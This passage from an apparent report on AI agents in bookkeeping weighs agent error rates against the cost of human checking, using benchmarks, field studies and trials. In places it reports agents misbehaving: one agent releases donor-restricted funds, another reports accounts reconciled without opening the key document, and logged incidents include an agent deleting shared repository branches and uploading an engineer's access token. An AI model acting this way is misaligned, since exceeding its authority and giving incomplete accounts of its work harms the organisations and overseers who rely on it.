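| Control | What it compares | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial balance | Total debits with total credits | An entry with only one side | A complete entry in the wrong account |
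| Bank reconciliation | The company's records with the bank's | A missing payment | A payment to a forger that appears in both |
| Invoice matching | The invoice with the order and the delivery receipt | A bill for goods nobody ordered | New bank details on an otherwise normal invoice |
| Budget review | Each account with its expected total | A large, unusual amount | A small error, or one that the budget repeats |

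Agents can do some of this checking. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes an agent that matches thousands of invoices to orders and receipts and drafts a query to the supplier about any that don't match. The accountant deals only with these exceptions.

A payment recorded in the wrong account can pass all four controls. Suppose a company pays $12,000 in January for a year's insurance, and the agent records the whole amount as an expense that month. It should have recorded the payment as an asset, prepaid insurance, and turned $1,000 of it into an expense each month.

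The debits still equal the credits, because the $12,000 has only gone to a different account, and the cash balance still matches the bank's. But January's reported profit is $11,000 too low, and each of the next 11 months' is $1,000 too high. These errors cancel out by the end of December, so an auditor who looks only at the annual accounts would find nothing wrong. By then, managers may have cut spending in February because January's profit looked worse than it was.

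Other errors grow over time. If the agent records a $5,000 repair as new equipment in January and copies that entry every month, by December it has recorded $60,000 of expenses as assets and, ignoring depreciation, overstated the year's profit by the same amount. If the company bases next year's budget on these accounts, the budget review won't reveal the error either.

Agents do make errors like these. In a test described in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 checked a simulated law firm's records of costs advanced to clients. The ledger of advances and the general ledger both showed a balance of $0.00, so the agent reported that they agreed and that the accounts needed no adjustment for now.

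They agreed because both left out the same cost. The firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers as an expense when it should have been an advance to a client. The agent found the bills but didn't open the document that determined how to treat them. It did find a labelling mistake worth $2,950, so a reader could easily think it had been thorough.

### Materiality and second signatures

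Auditors look only for material errors, meaning ones large enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts. A common starting threshold is 5% of pre-tax profit, or $100,000 for a company that earns $2 million before tax. The $60,000 of repairs would fall below that threshold, although auditors also add up the smaller errors they find.

Materiality is a poor guide to how much an agent may spend. A $40,000 payment to a forger is immaterial to this company's accounts, which can accurately record it as a loss, but the company has still lost the money. Spending a small amount can also break a rule. In one of Benchek and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted, because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. An organisation that did this with real money might have to answer to the donor, even if the sum was small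 compared with its budget.

Many firms require one person to prepare a large payment and another to release it. If each independently finds 80% of errors, together they find 96%. They will find fewer if the second person trusts the first one's signature. The rule also protects against fraud, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice.

If an agent takes over the first role, only one person still looks at the payment. A second agent could approve it, but might make the same errors as the first. The company could instead keep two human approvers for the largest payments, or add a different kind of check, such as calling the supplier on a number already on file.

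### Short tasks and long ones

Tests from 2026 show agents doing well on single bookkeeping tasks and much worse on the longer work of closing a month's accounts.

*The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), from the accounting software company DualEntry, consists of short tasks, such as choosing the account for a $450 payment to the office supplier Staples. Benchek and colleagues, who work for Mercor and the finance software company Ramp, simulated ten companies at the end of a month. An agent gets a brief request and has to find the relevant files itself, typically seven or eight. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* gives newer results on a smaller set of these tasks. *FinBalance* (2026) tests whether a model can produce the correct balance sheet from a set of business documents.

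| Test | Best result | Best result when every attempt must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| DualEntry: 101 short tasks | 91.1% of tasks (Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon) | 86.1% in three attempts (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| *FinBalance*: 710 sets of records | 46% of balance sheets exactly right | Not given |
| Benchek and colleagues, July 2026: 160 month-end tasks | 56.4% of grading criteria (Claude Fable 5) | 2.6% of tasks in eight attempts (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
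| Mercor's newer results: 100 month-end tasks | 71.5% of grading criteria | Not given |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable because their tasks differ. Mercor still finds that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. In the July version, 58% of the tasks were not fully solved by any model, even with eight attempts each.

Real bookkeeping is probably easier than the month-end tests, because Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were hard for three earlier frontier models, and the agents couldn't ask questions. DualEntry's scores, however, may be too high, since an answer can pass with 0.8 out of 1.

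Sorting transactions into accounts is the strongest case for letting an agent work alone. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reported that none of 19 models had reached 70% accuracy on 17,792 real transactions in a test by Digits, an accounting software company. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* later reported that frontier models beat outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. In a test by DualEntry, another accounting software company, three models classified every transaction correctly, but there were only 13 such tasks, so their true error rate could still be about 20%.

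Reconciliation can't find most of the errors that remain. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models. Depending on the model, 59% to 79% were reasoning failures, and none involved tool use. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that identifies a discrepancy early on and then leaves it out of its final journal entry.

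*MBABench-2.0* (2026) found the same pattern in financial spreadsheets. Misreading or poor professional judgement caused 85% of the faulty attempts by Claude and GPT agents and 52% of those by weaker agents, which more often failed to build or deliver the spreadsheet properly. The stronger agents made fewer errors overall but no fewer errors of judgement. When a firm upgrades its agent, φ may therefore fall along with the error rate, because the new agent no longer makes the errors that were easy to catch.

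Better software around the model doesn't help much with this. For Benchek and colleagues' tests, Ramp designed a system similar to its own, with helper agents and checks on how the agent uses its tools. The system raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

A program that checks the arithmetic can help more. In *FinBalance*, researchers ran a model's journal entries through a reliable ledger program and gave the model the results, which raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points. But smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying inconsistencies in the documents, possibly because they concentrated on making the totals agree. A company that adds such a program should test whether its agent still reports contradictory documents.

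None of these results shows what happens when an agent keeps the same books for a year. AccountingBench, a 2025 test by Penrose, examined this using a year of records from a real software company. According to Public Accountant, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later, the models' mistakes compounded until balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Newer models may do much better, but Benchek and colleagues' test can't show whether they do, because each of its simulated companies stops at a single month-end.

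### Do accountants catch the AI's errors?

The best field evidence comes from a study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The transaction data came from a company whose AI-based accounting software suggests how to classify a transaction and gives a confidence score.

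Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), which quotes a study of these accountants, reports that extensive users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry and more time communicating with clients and checking quality. AI users finished each month's accounts 7.5 days sooner, in about two weeks instead of three.

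The ledgers also became more detailed, with 12% more accounts in use. Choi and Xie treat this as a sign of better reporting, and it may be, since a company learns more from separate totals for software and travel than from one for "other expenses". But the number of accounts doesn't measure accuracy, because an agent that scattered similar expenses over several wrong accounts would also increase it.

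Accountants also chose whether to use AI, and those who adopted it may have been more efficient already. Choi and Xie (2024) acknowledge this problem in their registration of *Human + AI in Accounting* and plan an experiment that would randomly give some accountants AI assistance. In a pilot, those with AI classified transactions faster and more accurately, according to the blog post. The pilot is better evidence on accuracy than the ledgers are, though its tasks were artificial.

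How accountants used the confidence scores depended heavily on their experience. CFO Dive reported that experienced accountants intervened more often when the score was low, while less experienced ones might rely on the AI anyway. Stanford Graduate School of Business also describes junior staff as more likely to accept a suggestion at face value, even when the software flags it as uncertain. MIT Sloan quotes Choi and Xie's concern that accountants in general "tend to still follow AI's suggestions" on uncertain transactions.

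This is a problem for any firm that plans to let an agent finish the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person. If that person is a trainee who approves the agent's best guess, the review adds very little. The firm would do better to send low-confidence entries to senior staff, or to hide the agent's suggestion until the reviewer has picked an account.

Experienced accountants also used AI more than their colleagues did for categorising transactions, but less for accruals, which require estimating costs the company owes but hasn't yet paid. That matches the 2026 tests, in which Benchek and colleagues found schedules and accruals to be the hardest of four categories.

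### OCBC's source-of-wealth memos

Before a private bank accepts a wealthy client, it needs to know where the money came from. At Bank of Singapore, the private bank of the Singaporean group OCBC, relationship managers and compliance staff set this out in a source-of-wealth memo. IMDA describes how agents now help:

1. A predefined workflow starts the agents, which can't start work on their own.
2. They extract figures from documents such as tax submissions, company reports, property records and dividend statements.
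3. They draft a memo using the bank's guidelines and benchmarks, and check it.
4. People review the work at critical points, including after the agents have assessed the financial documents, and give the final approval.

IMDA summarises the agents' powers as "No decision authority". The agents don't decide whether to accept a client or grant credit. Relationship managers review and refine the drafts, then submit them to the bank's compliance teams as part of its anti-money-laundering controls, according to Family Wealth Report. OCBC also monitors all its generative AI centrally for accuracy and invented facts, The Straits Times (2025) reported.

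The bank expects to cut the time it takes to produce a report from ten days to one hour, according to finews.asia's *BOS Deploys AI Tool to Automate KYC Process*. It evidently thinks it can do this while keeping the approvals.

The restriction makes sense because a money launderer whom the bank wrongly accepts, like the sender of a forged invoice, won't complain. By the time investigators find out, the money may have left the account, and closing it won't bring the money back. The compliance teams are an important second check because a relationship manager may want to win the client. But if both reviewers read only the memo, neither can find a company that the agent left out, so someone has to check the documents in at least some cases.

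AI powers more than six million decisions a day across the OCBC group, according to Bank of Singapore. Many of these may be recommendations, and the AI may be much simpler than an agent, but the figure suggests that OCBC's caution applies to specific tasks rather than to AI decisions in general. *OCBC Uses AI To Ease Wealthy Clients' Onboarding Pain* (Cheesley, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the bank was introducing an agent platform called HELIOS for checks on its customers.

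### Entries that post themselves

Some bookkeeping agents finish work alone. Ramp lets accountants decide where its Stack agents run autonomously and where they stop for review. In Ramp's example, an agent posts a recurring monthly entry directly to the accounting system, but waits for a person when a reconciliation turns up a discrepancy.

Both examples fit the checking rule. A recurring entry has the same accounts and often the same amount as last month, so a program can check most of it, and an accountant can reverse the entry by posting another. The main danger is that the agent will repeat a wrong first entry every month, as with the $5,000 repairs. A person should therefore review the entry the first time and whenever the underlying contract changes.

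Another Ramp agent classifies spending and marks some transactions as ready to send to the company's accounts. Ramp claims 98% accuracy for these, according to CFOtech. If that is right, a 50-cent check that finds 80% of the errors saves money only when a wrong entry costs at least $31 more to deal with later than at the time of the check. A taxi fare in the wrong travel account rarely costs that much, but equipment wrongly recorded as an expense could.

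The 98% figure comes from a vendor and excludes transactions the agent didn't mark as ready. An agent can raise its accuracy by marking fewer transactions, which leaves more work for people. A buyer should ask for both the accuracy and the share of transactions marked as ready, and for the share of errors by value as well as by count.

OCBC and Ramp's customers can both be right about how much autonomy to give agents. A bookkeeping error usually stays inside the company, where someone can correct it, but a wrong decision about a client lets outside money into the financial system.

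### Caution by evidence or by law?

Financial firms have duties that don't depend on how accurate their agents are. Singapore's anti-money-laundering rules require a bank to establish where a higher-risk customer's wealth comes from, and the bank remains responsible even if an agent drafts the memo on it. In the United States, FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, requires brokers to supervise their business whatever technology they use. In the UK, the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for their part of a firm.

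Most guidance written specifically for AI isn't binding. IMDA's framework is voluntary, and IMDA isn't a financial regulator. Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on managing AI risk in November 2025. MAS guidelines don't have the force of law, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm. FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists agents that act without human approval among the risks firms should consider, but it creates no new requirements.

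These duties make a firm responsible for its agents' errors but largely let it decide where a person should check their work. They also raise H, because an error can lead to a fine or the loss of a licence. A bank may reasonably want a person to approve a decision even if the agent makes fewer errors than its staff, because the bank has to explain the decision to a regulator afterwards.

Agents make enough measured errors when closing a month's accounts to justify keeping a reviewer. Their error rates on routine transactions look low enough to let them post small entries alone, with audits. Legal duty explains OCBC's restriction more easily than error rates do, because IMDA reports no error rate for the memos. The bank could measure one by having compliance staff rebuild a random sample of memos from the original documents and count what the agents and the relationship managers both missed.

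## When does checking cost more than the agent saves?

Checking costs more than an agent saves when running the agent, checking its work and redoing the failures takes longer than doing the task by hand. Suppose a task takes a person M minutes. Running the agent takes a minutes of that person's time, and checking the output takes v. The person accepts a share s of the outputs and redoes the rest from scratch. The average time with the agent is then

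a + v + (1 − s)M

This is less than M, and the agent therefore saves time, when

a + v < sM

The table shows how short the check must be if a is 2 minutes.

| Time by hand | 50% of outputs accepted | 70% accepted | 90% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Under 3 minutes | Under 5 minutes | Under 7 minutes |
| 60 minutes | Under 28 minutes | Under 40 minutes | Under 52 minutes |
| 400 minutes | Under 198 minutes | Under 278 minutes | Under 358 minutes |

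Short tasks often fail this test because the check doesn't shrink as much as the task does. Replying to a customer might take ten minutes, including six to read the customer's history. A careful checker has to read the same history, which takes longer than the five minutes available for checking at 70% acceptance.

If the person can do other work while the agent runs, *a* includes only the time to write the instructions and return to the task. The formula assumes that the person redoes the whole task when the agent gets it wrong. Fixing a nearly correct draft takes less time than that, but cleaning up after an agent that changed the wrong files may take longer than doing the original task.

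*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who found that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work. In that case a + v is greater than M, so using the agent would waste time even if the user accepted everything it produced. People are more likely to post about frustrating experiences, so the post doesn't show how common the problem is.

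### Ninety times faster, or 1.12 times?

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI models on office tasks from 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 minutes to review a model's draft. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used these figures to estimate how much time a model saves when an expert reviews every draft. Their calculation is the same as the one above, where s is the share of drafts that graders preferred to a human expert's work.

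| Model | Drafts better than the expert's | Speed without review | Speed with one try, then a redo by hand | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft. Adding the expert's 109-minute review and a redo of 61% of the tasks brings the average to 360 minutes per task, only 1.12 times as fast as the expert's 404 minutes alone. To break even, (4.5 + 109) ÷ 404, or 28%, of the drafts must be good enough to use. By that measure, o4-mini barely saves time, and GPT-4o takes longer than the expert working alone. Retrying GPT-4o would take even longer, because the expert would need eight reviews of almost two hours each to get one good draft.

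These estimates are probably too low. An expert would presumably keep a draft that was as good as their own, or slightly worse but usable. When other experts rated the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, they called only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If experts redid only the bad or catastrophic drafts, they would accept at least 82% of all drafts, and GPT-5 would make the work about 2.2 times as fast. The estimated review time may also be too high, since it comes from graders who were comparing several pieces of work.

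The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones would do much better, but their drafts would still take time to review. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) calculates that GPT-5 could make this workflow at most 3.56 times as fast, even if every draft were perfect. Producing the drafts instantly would raise that limit only to 3.7 times.

### Errors that the check misses

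GDPval's calculation assumes that the review finds everything, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. To include missed errors, let e be the extra share of finished work that contains an error, compared with work by hand, and D the average cost of such an error in minutes. The agent is then worth using when

sM − a − v > eD

Lijo suggests reporting the break-even value of D, so that readers can compare it with the time they would lose to an error. For the 60-minute task, with 70% of outputs accepted and a 20-minute check, the agent saves 20 minutes per task. If using the agent leaves errors in 3 more outputs per 100 than having a person do the work, the agent is worth using as long as each error wastes less than 667 minutes, or about 11 hours.

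If the checker instead spends only 10 minutes and misses 5 more errors in every 100 outputs, the agent appears to save 33 minutes per task rather than 20. Ten of the extra 13 minutes come from the shorter check, and the other three come from not redoing the work with missed errors. The shorter check is worthwhile only if a missed error does less harm than losing 260 minutes (13 ÷ 0.05).

Lijo applies the same method to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, but were right only 60.0% of the time. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes of a consultant's time, which seems unlikely for advice that a client might follow.

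The errors that people miss may also be worse than average. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. A company that estimates D from the errors its checkers catch could therefore set it too low.

### How much checking does a better agent need?

If an agent improves, a sensible checker will spend less time on each output. Lijo models this by assuming the time a checker needs to find an error follows an exponential distribution, like the time to notice a wrong payment in the earlier example. The table uses Lijo's example, in which fixing an error takes 10 minutes and missing it loses 600 minutes.

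| Agent's error rate | Average time to find an error that is present | Best checking time | Outputs with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 minutes | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 5 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 2.5 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 0.42% |

The agent in the second row makes a tenth as many errors as the one in the first, but just as many get past the checker. The checker should stop when another minute of checking costs more than it is likely to save, which happens when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%, whatever it was at the start. A better agent therefore makes the work faster, but it makes the work more accurate only if its error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking isn't worthwhile at all. Making errors easier to find, as in the third row, reduces both the checking time and the number of errors that get through.

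So the clerk in the earlier example, who relaxed when the agent improved, may have been behaving reasonably. But the exact result depends on the exponential assumption, and with other patterns of finding errors, the share of missed errors changes somewhat as the agent improves.

A checker who trusts the agent too much loses more time than they save. If the error rate is 10% but the checker believes it is 1%, they check each output for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. This appears to save about 12 minutes per output, but they lose 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. A checker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

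Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial briefs written by another model. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer corrected every error. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. The reviewer usually checked either all nine figures or none, so it didn't adjust its effort as gradually as Lijo's formula recommends.

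In another case from the experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 20 briefs and Sonnet checked them, which cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long. The checking was wasted because Haiku had made no mistakes for Sonnet to correct.

### When workers decide whether to check

The formulas so far assume that whoever decides how much to check also bears the full loss from errors. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model a worker who does all the checking but bears only part of that loss. The worker can do the task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. If a check finds an error, the worker redoes the task.

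A worker gains nothing by mixing these options across identical tasks. If the worker is better off delegating one task than doing it by hand, the same is true of the next, so a small change in the worker's ability can change how they do all their work.

Suppose a worker gets 75% of reports right by hand and values the effort at $3 per report. A correct report is worth $40 more to the worker than a wrong one, and $200 more to the employer. Checking an AI's report takes effort the worker values at $1. The table shows what this worker would choose, and how many reports would be right, for different levels of checking skill and AI accuracy.

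| Share of AI errors the worker's check finds | AI is right 65% of the time | AI is right 70% of the time | AI is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | By hand: 75% right | Unchecked: 70% right | Unchecked: 80% right |
| 21% | By hand: 75% right | Checked: 75% right | Checked: 83% right |
| 22% | Checked: 71% right | Checked: 75% right | Checked: 83% right |
| 80% | Checked: 86% right | Checked: 88% right | Checked: 92% right |

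In the first column, a worker who finds 21% of errors does everything by hand, while one who finds 22% delegates everything. The slightly better checker produces worse work, because finding 22% of errors makes delegation attractive to the worker but doesn't make up for the AI's errors.

The top row shows how a better AI can lower quality. When the AI is right 65% of the time, delegating a report without checking it saves the worker $3 of effort but loses an expected $4 because the report is less likely to be correct, so the worker writes it by hand. When the AI improves to 70%, the expected loss falls to $2 and the worker delegates. The share of correct reports then falls from 75% to 70%, which costs the employer $10 per report. Quality recovers only when the AI becomes more accurate than the worker.

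The workers in this model aren't lazy or biased, so telling them to be careful may not change much. Raising their stake in the result can help. If success were worth $80 to the worker in the top row, they would go back to writing reports by hand when the AI is right 70% of the time. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also suggest paying workers directly for checking where an employer can observe it, and find that this leads more workers to check. The problem gets worse if workers overestimate the AI.

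One clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases, from a dataset covering 33 clinicians, illustrate how real data could supply the model's quantities. A diagnosis counts as correct only if it matches expert labels for all 14 possible conditions. With AI, the clinician's average time per case fell from 172.5 to 116.8 seconds, and the share of correct diagnoses fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. The AI alone was correct in 36.8% of cases.

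By Lijo's method, the time saved would justify the extra errors only if avoiding a wrong diagnosis were worth less than about 18 minutes of the clinician's time. But accuracy fell by only two cases, from 17 correct to 15, which could easily be chance. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi present the example to show how to map data to the model, not to test the model.

### METR's two trials

The best-known experiment on whether AI saves programmers time is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of METR, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. Tasks that allowed AI took 19% longer than those that didn't, although the developers believed afterwards that AI had shortened them by 20%.

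The 19% figure describes the effect on a typical task, but Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI raised total hours by 24%. AI could have helped on somewhere between 3% and 82% of the tasks. The range is so wide because developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way.

It isn't clear how much of the slowdown came from checking. After another programmer reviewed their work, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on fixes for tasks where they could use AI and 9.7 minutes for tasks where they couldn't, but the difference could be due to chance.

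METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results as changes in task time, so a negative number means that AI saved time:

- For the returning developers, the change was −18%, with a confidence interval from −38% to +9%.
- For the new developers, it was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%.

Both intervals include zero, but METR has a more serious reason to distrust the results. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most.

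METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more developers. Some developers found it hard to report how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much.

If developers refuse to do a task by hand, they must expect the agent to save them a lot of time or effort, though the first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong. A company can avoid some of the trial's problems by choosing the tasks itself and counting the time its staff spend on instructions, checks and repairs. In a 2026 survey, METR asks about speed and value separately, because producing something faster doesn't necessarily make it more valuable.

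### More code, but how much more software?

Larger studies, though not randomised trials, show clear gains in programmers' output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

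Developers did not revert a larger share of changes. The changes also got larger, so people weren't just splitting the same work into more pieces. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI under their most cautious main model, and a smaller gain under some alternatives.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It coped mostly by giving each pull request less human attention.

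| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there are now about 310. The number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers weren't doing less work overall.

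The company reduced v in the formula, and the measured gain doesn't account for any errors that got through as a result. Revert rates miss security flaws and poor design, as the earlier software cases showed. He et al. conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out slower damage.

Other studies also find little human review, though not always because AI wrote the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests made by people working with AI had no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, AI pull requests typically had a review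 rate 8.1 percentage points lower than others. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people. At He and colleagues' company, too, AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month.

More pull requests don't necessarily lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

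| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Suppose human effort stays the same and 1% more code raises a stage's output by 0.5%. Doubling the code would then raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

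Review probably explains part of the gap. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, even though they didn't need more rounds of revision. The extra time seems to have been spent waiting for reviewers. Much of the fall in Demirer and colleagues' table also comes between pull requests and releases, where review takes place.

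But between those stages, somebody also has to decide what to release, combine the changes and fix what doesn't work together. Demirer and colleagues infer the elasticity from how the gains shrink, without measuring how long review takes. The fall from 17.3 times as many lines to 2.5 times as many pull requests happens before formal review, and may be partly because AI writes longer code than people do. The releases figure also excludes agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, so the gap is a little smaller than it first appears.

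Faster review might still not produce more useful software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally grew, but their total use in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

### Is checking the limit on growth?

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that automation is getting cheaper faster than verification. If this continues, agents will be able to do more and more work that people can't afford to check, and verification will become "the binding constraint on growth". According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), Catalini attributes this constraint to biological limits on how fast people can check work. Companies that deploy unchecked agents may produce a "hollow economy", which uses real resources to improve speed, volume and other visible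 measures while quality declines.

Automated checking can get cheaper too, and its use can grow quickly. The company that He and colleagues studied went from automated review of 19% of its pull requests to 84% in little more than a year. Catalini, Hui and Wu think that better monitoring and faster training of experts could increase the capacity to verify. Their argument only requires checking to get cheaper more slowly than doing the work.

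The table uses GDPval's averages to show when this would matter. It compares the speed of the work with that of an expert working alone, assuming that an agent takes 4.5 minutes per draft and the expert redoes every rejected draft.

| Share of drafts accepted | Review takes 109 minutes | Review takes 27 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.12× | 1.45× |
| 90% | 2.6× | 5.6× |

At 39% acceptance, a better agent helps much more than faster review. At 90%, review is the main limit, because further improvements in the agent can't raise the speedup above 3.56 times unless review also gets faster.

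It then matters whether automated checks can replace the expert's 109 minutes or only add to them. The AI reviews in the earlier study of code patches were cheap, but even the best missed almost half of the wrong patches. A company could afford to run such reviews on everything and still not know whether much of it was right. The reply to Catalini, Hui and Wu is strongest where a program can compare the output with a known answer, as with PostHog's parser. Their argument is more convincing for work such as legal advice or strategy, where checking takes about as much judgement as doing the work.

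### Making checks cheaper

A company that is losing time on an agent has options besides giving up on it or skipping the checks. The table shows how three changes would affect the average time for the earlier 60-minute task, with 2 minutes of instructions, a 20-minute check and 70% of outputs correct. It assumes that the check finds every error.

| Method | Average time per task | Time saved | Outputs that go out wrong |
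|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks every output | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | None |
| Automated tests reject two-thirds of the bad outputs first | 29.5 minutes | 30.5 minutes | None |
| The agent delivers six smaller pieces | 35.5 minutes | 24.5 minutes | None |
| A person checks one output in five | 9.6 minutes | 50.4 minutes | 24% |

Better tests help because the agent can try again before a person sees the output. If each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, 87.5% of the outputs that pass the tests are correct, so the person redoes far fewer. Each check still takes 20 minutes, and tests that also showed the reviewer where to look would save more time. Retrying works only if the tests reject bad outputs without rejecting many good ones.

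Smaller outputs reduce repair time because the person can redo only the part that is wrong. Suppose the work is split into six pieces that each need 2 minutes of instructions, and the chance that all six are right is still 70%. The person then spends about 3.5 minutes on repairs instead of 18, but 12 minutes on instructions instead of 2. If the instructions took 3 minutes per piece, the smaller outputs would save less time than the single large one. They would also need more checking if the pieces had to fit together.

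Checking a sample saves the most time but lets errors through. In this example, checking one output in five instead of all of them saves another 30.4 minutes per task, but 24 in every 100 outputs go out wrong. That is worthwhile only if each of those errors causes less than about two hours of extra work. If the agent were right 98% of the time, 1.6 in 100 outputs would go out wrong, and the limit would rise to about 18 hours per error.

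## What should AI labs tell customers about suitable autonomy?

A lab that sells an AI agent can measure how often the agent makes mistakes and what kinds it makes, but it can't know how much a mistake would harm a particular customer, who would notice it, or whether anyone could undo it. The checking rule depends on both kinds of information, so neither the lab nor the customer can choose the right level of autonomy alone.

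### What each side knows

The table divides up the quantities in the rule for a company whose agent pays invoices.

| Quantity | What the lab can supply | What the customer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Test results for each kind of task and each version of the model | Results on its own invoices |
| Detection probability | Which kinds of error tend to pass ordinary checks | The share of errors its own staff and software catch |
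| Loss | Examples from past incidents | What a wrong payment costs, and how often somebody notices in time |
| Reversibility | Which of the agent's tools have an undo function | How long its bank can recall a payment |
| Verification cost | Logs and reports that are quick to read | Wages, and minutes per check |

A lab can't fill in the right-hand column by watching how customers use its models. In its February study, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and a person might have later reviewed the work of an agent that seemed to run alone.

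A lab sees failures from many more users than any one customer has. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents misbehaved. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A small company might use an agent for years without seeing either error, so it would find no reason in its own records to guard against them.

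Many customers buy their agent from a software company that builds on a lab's model, so the lab, the software company and the customer each have only part of the relevant knowledge. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, whose business customers assemble agents from templates. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers have no way to inspect the model. The lab's test results help these customers only if the software company passes them on, along with the results of its own tests of the finished agent.

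### What labs tell customers now

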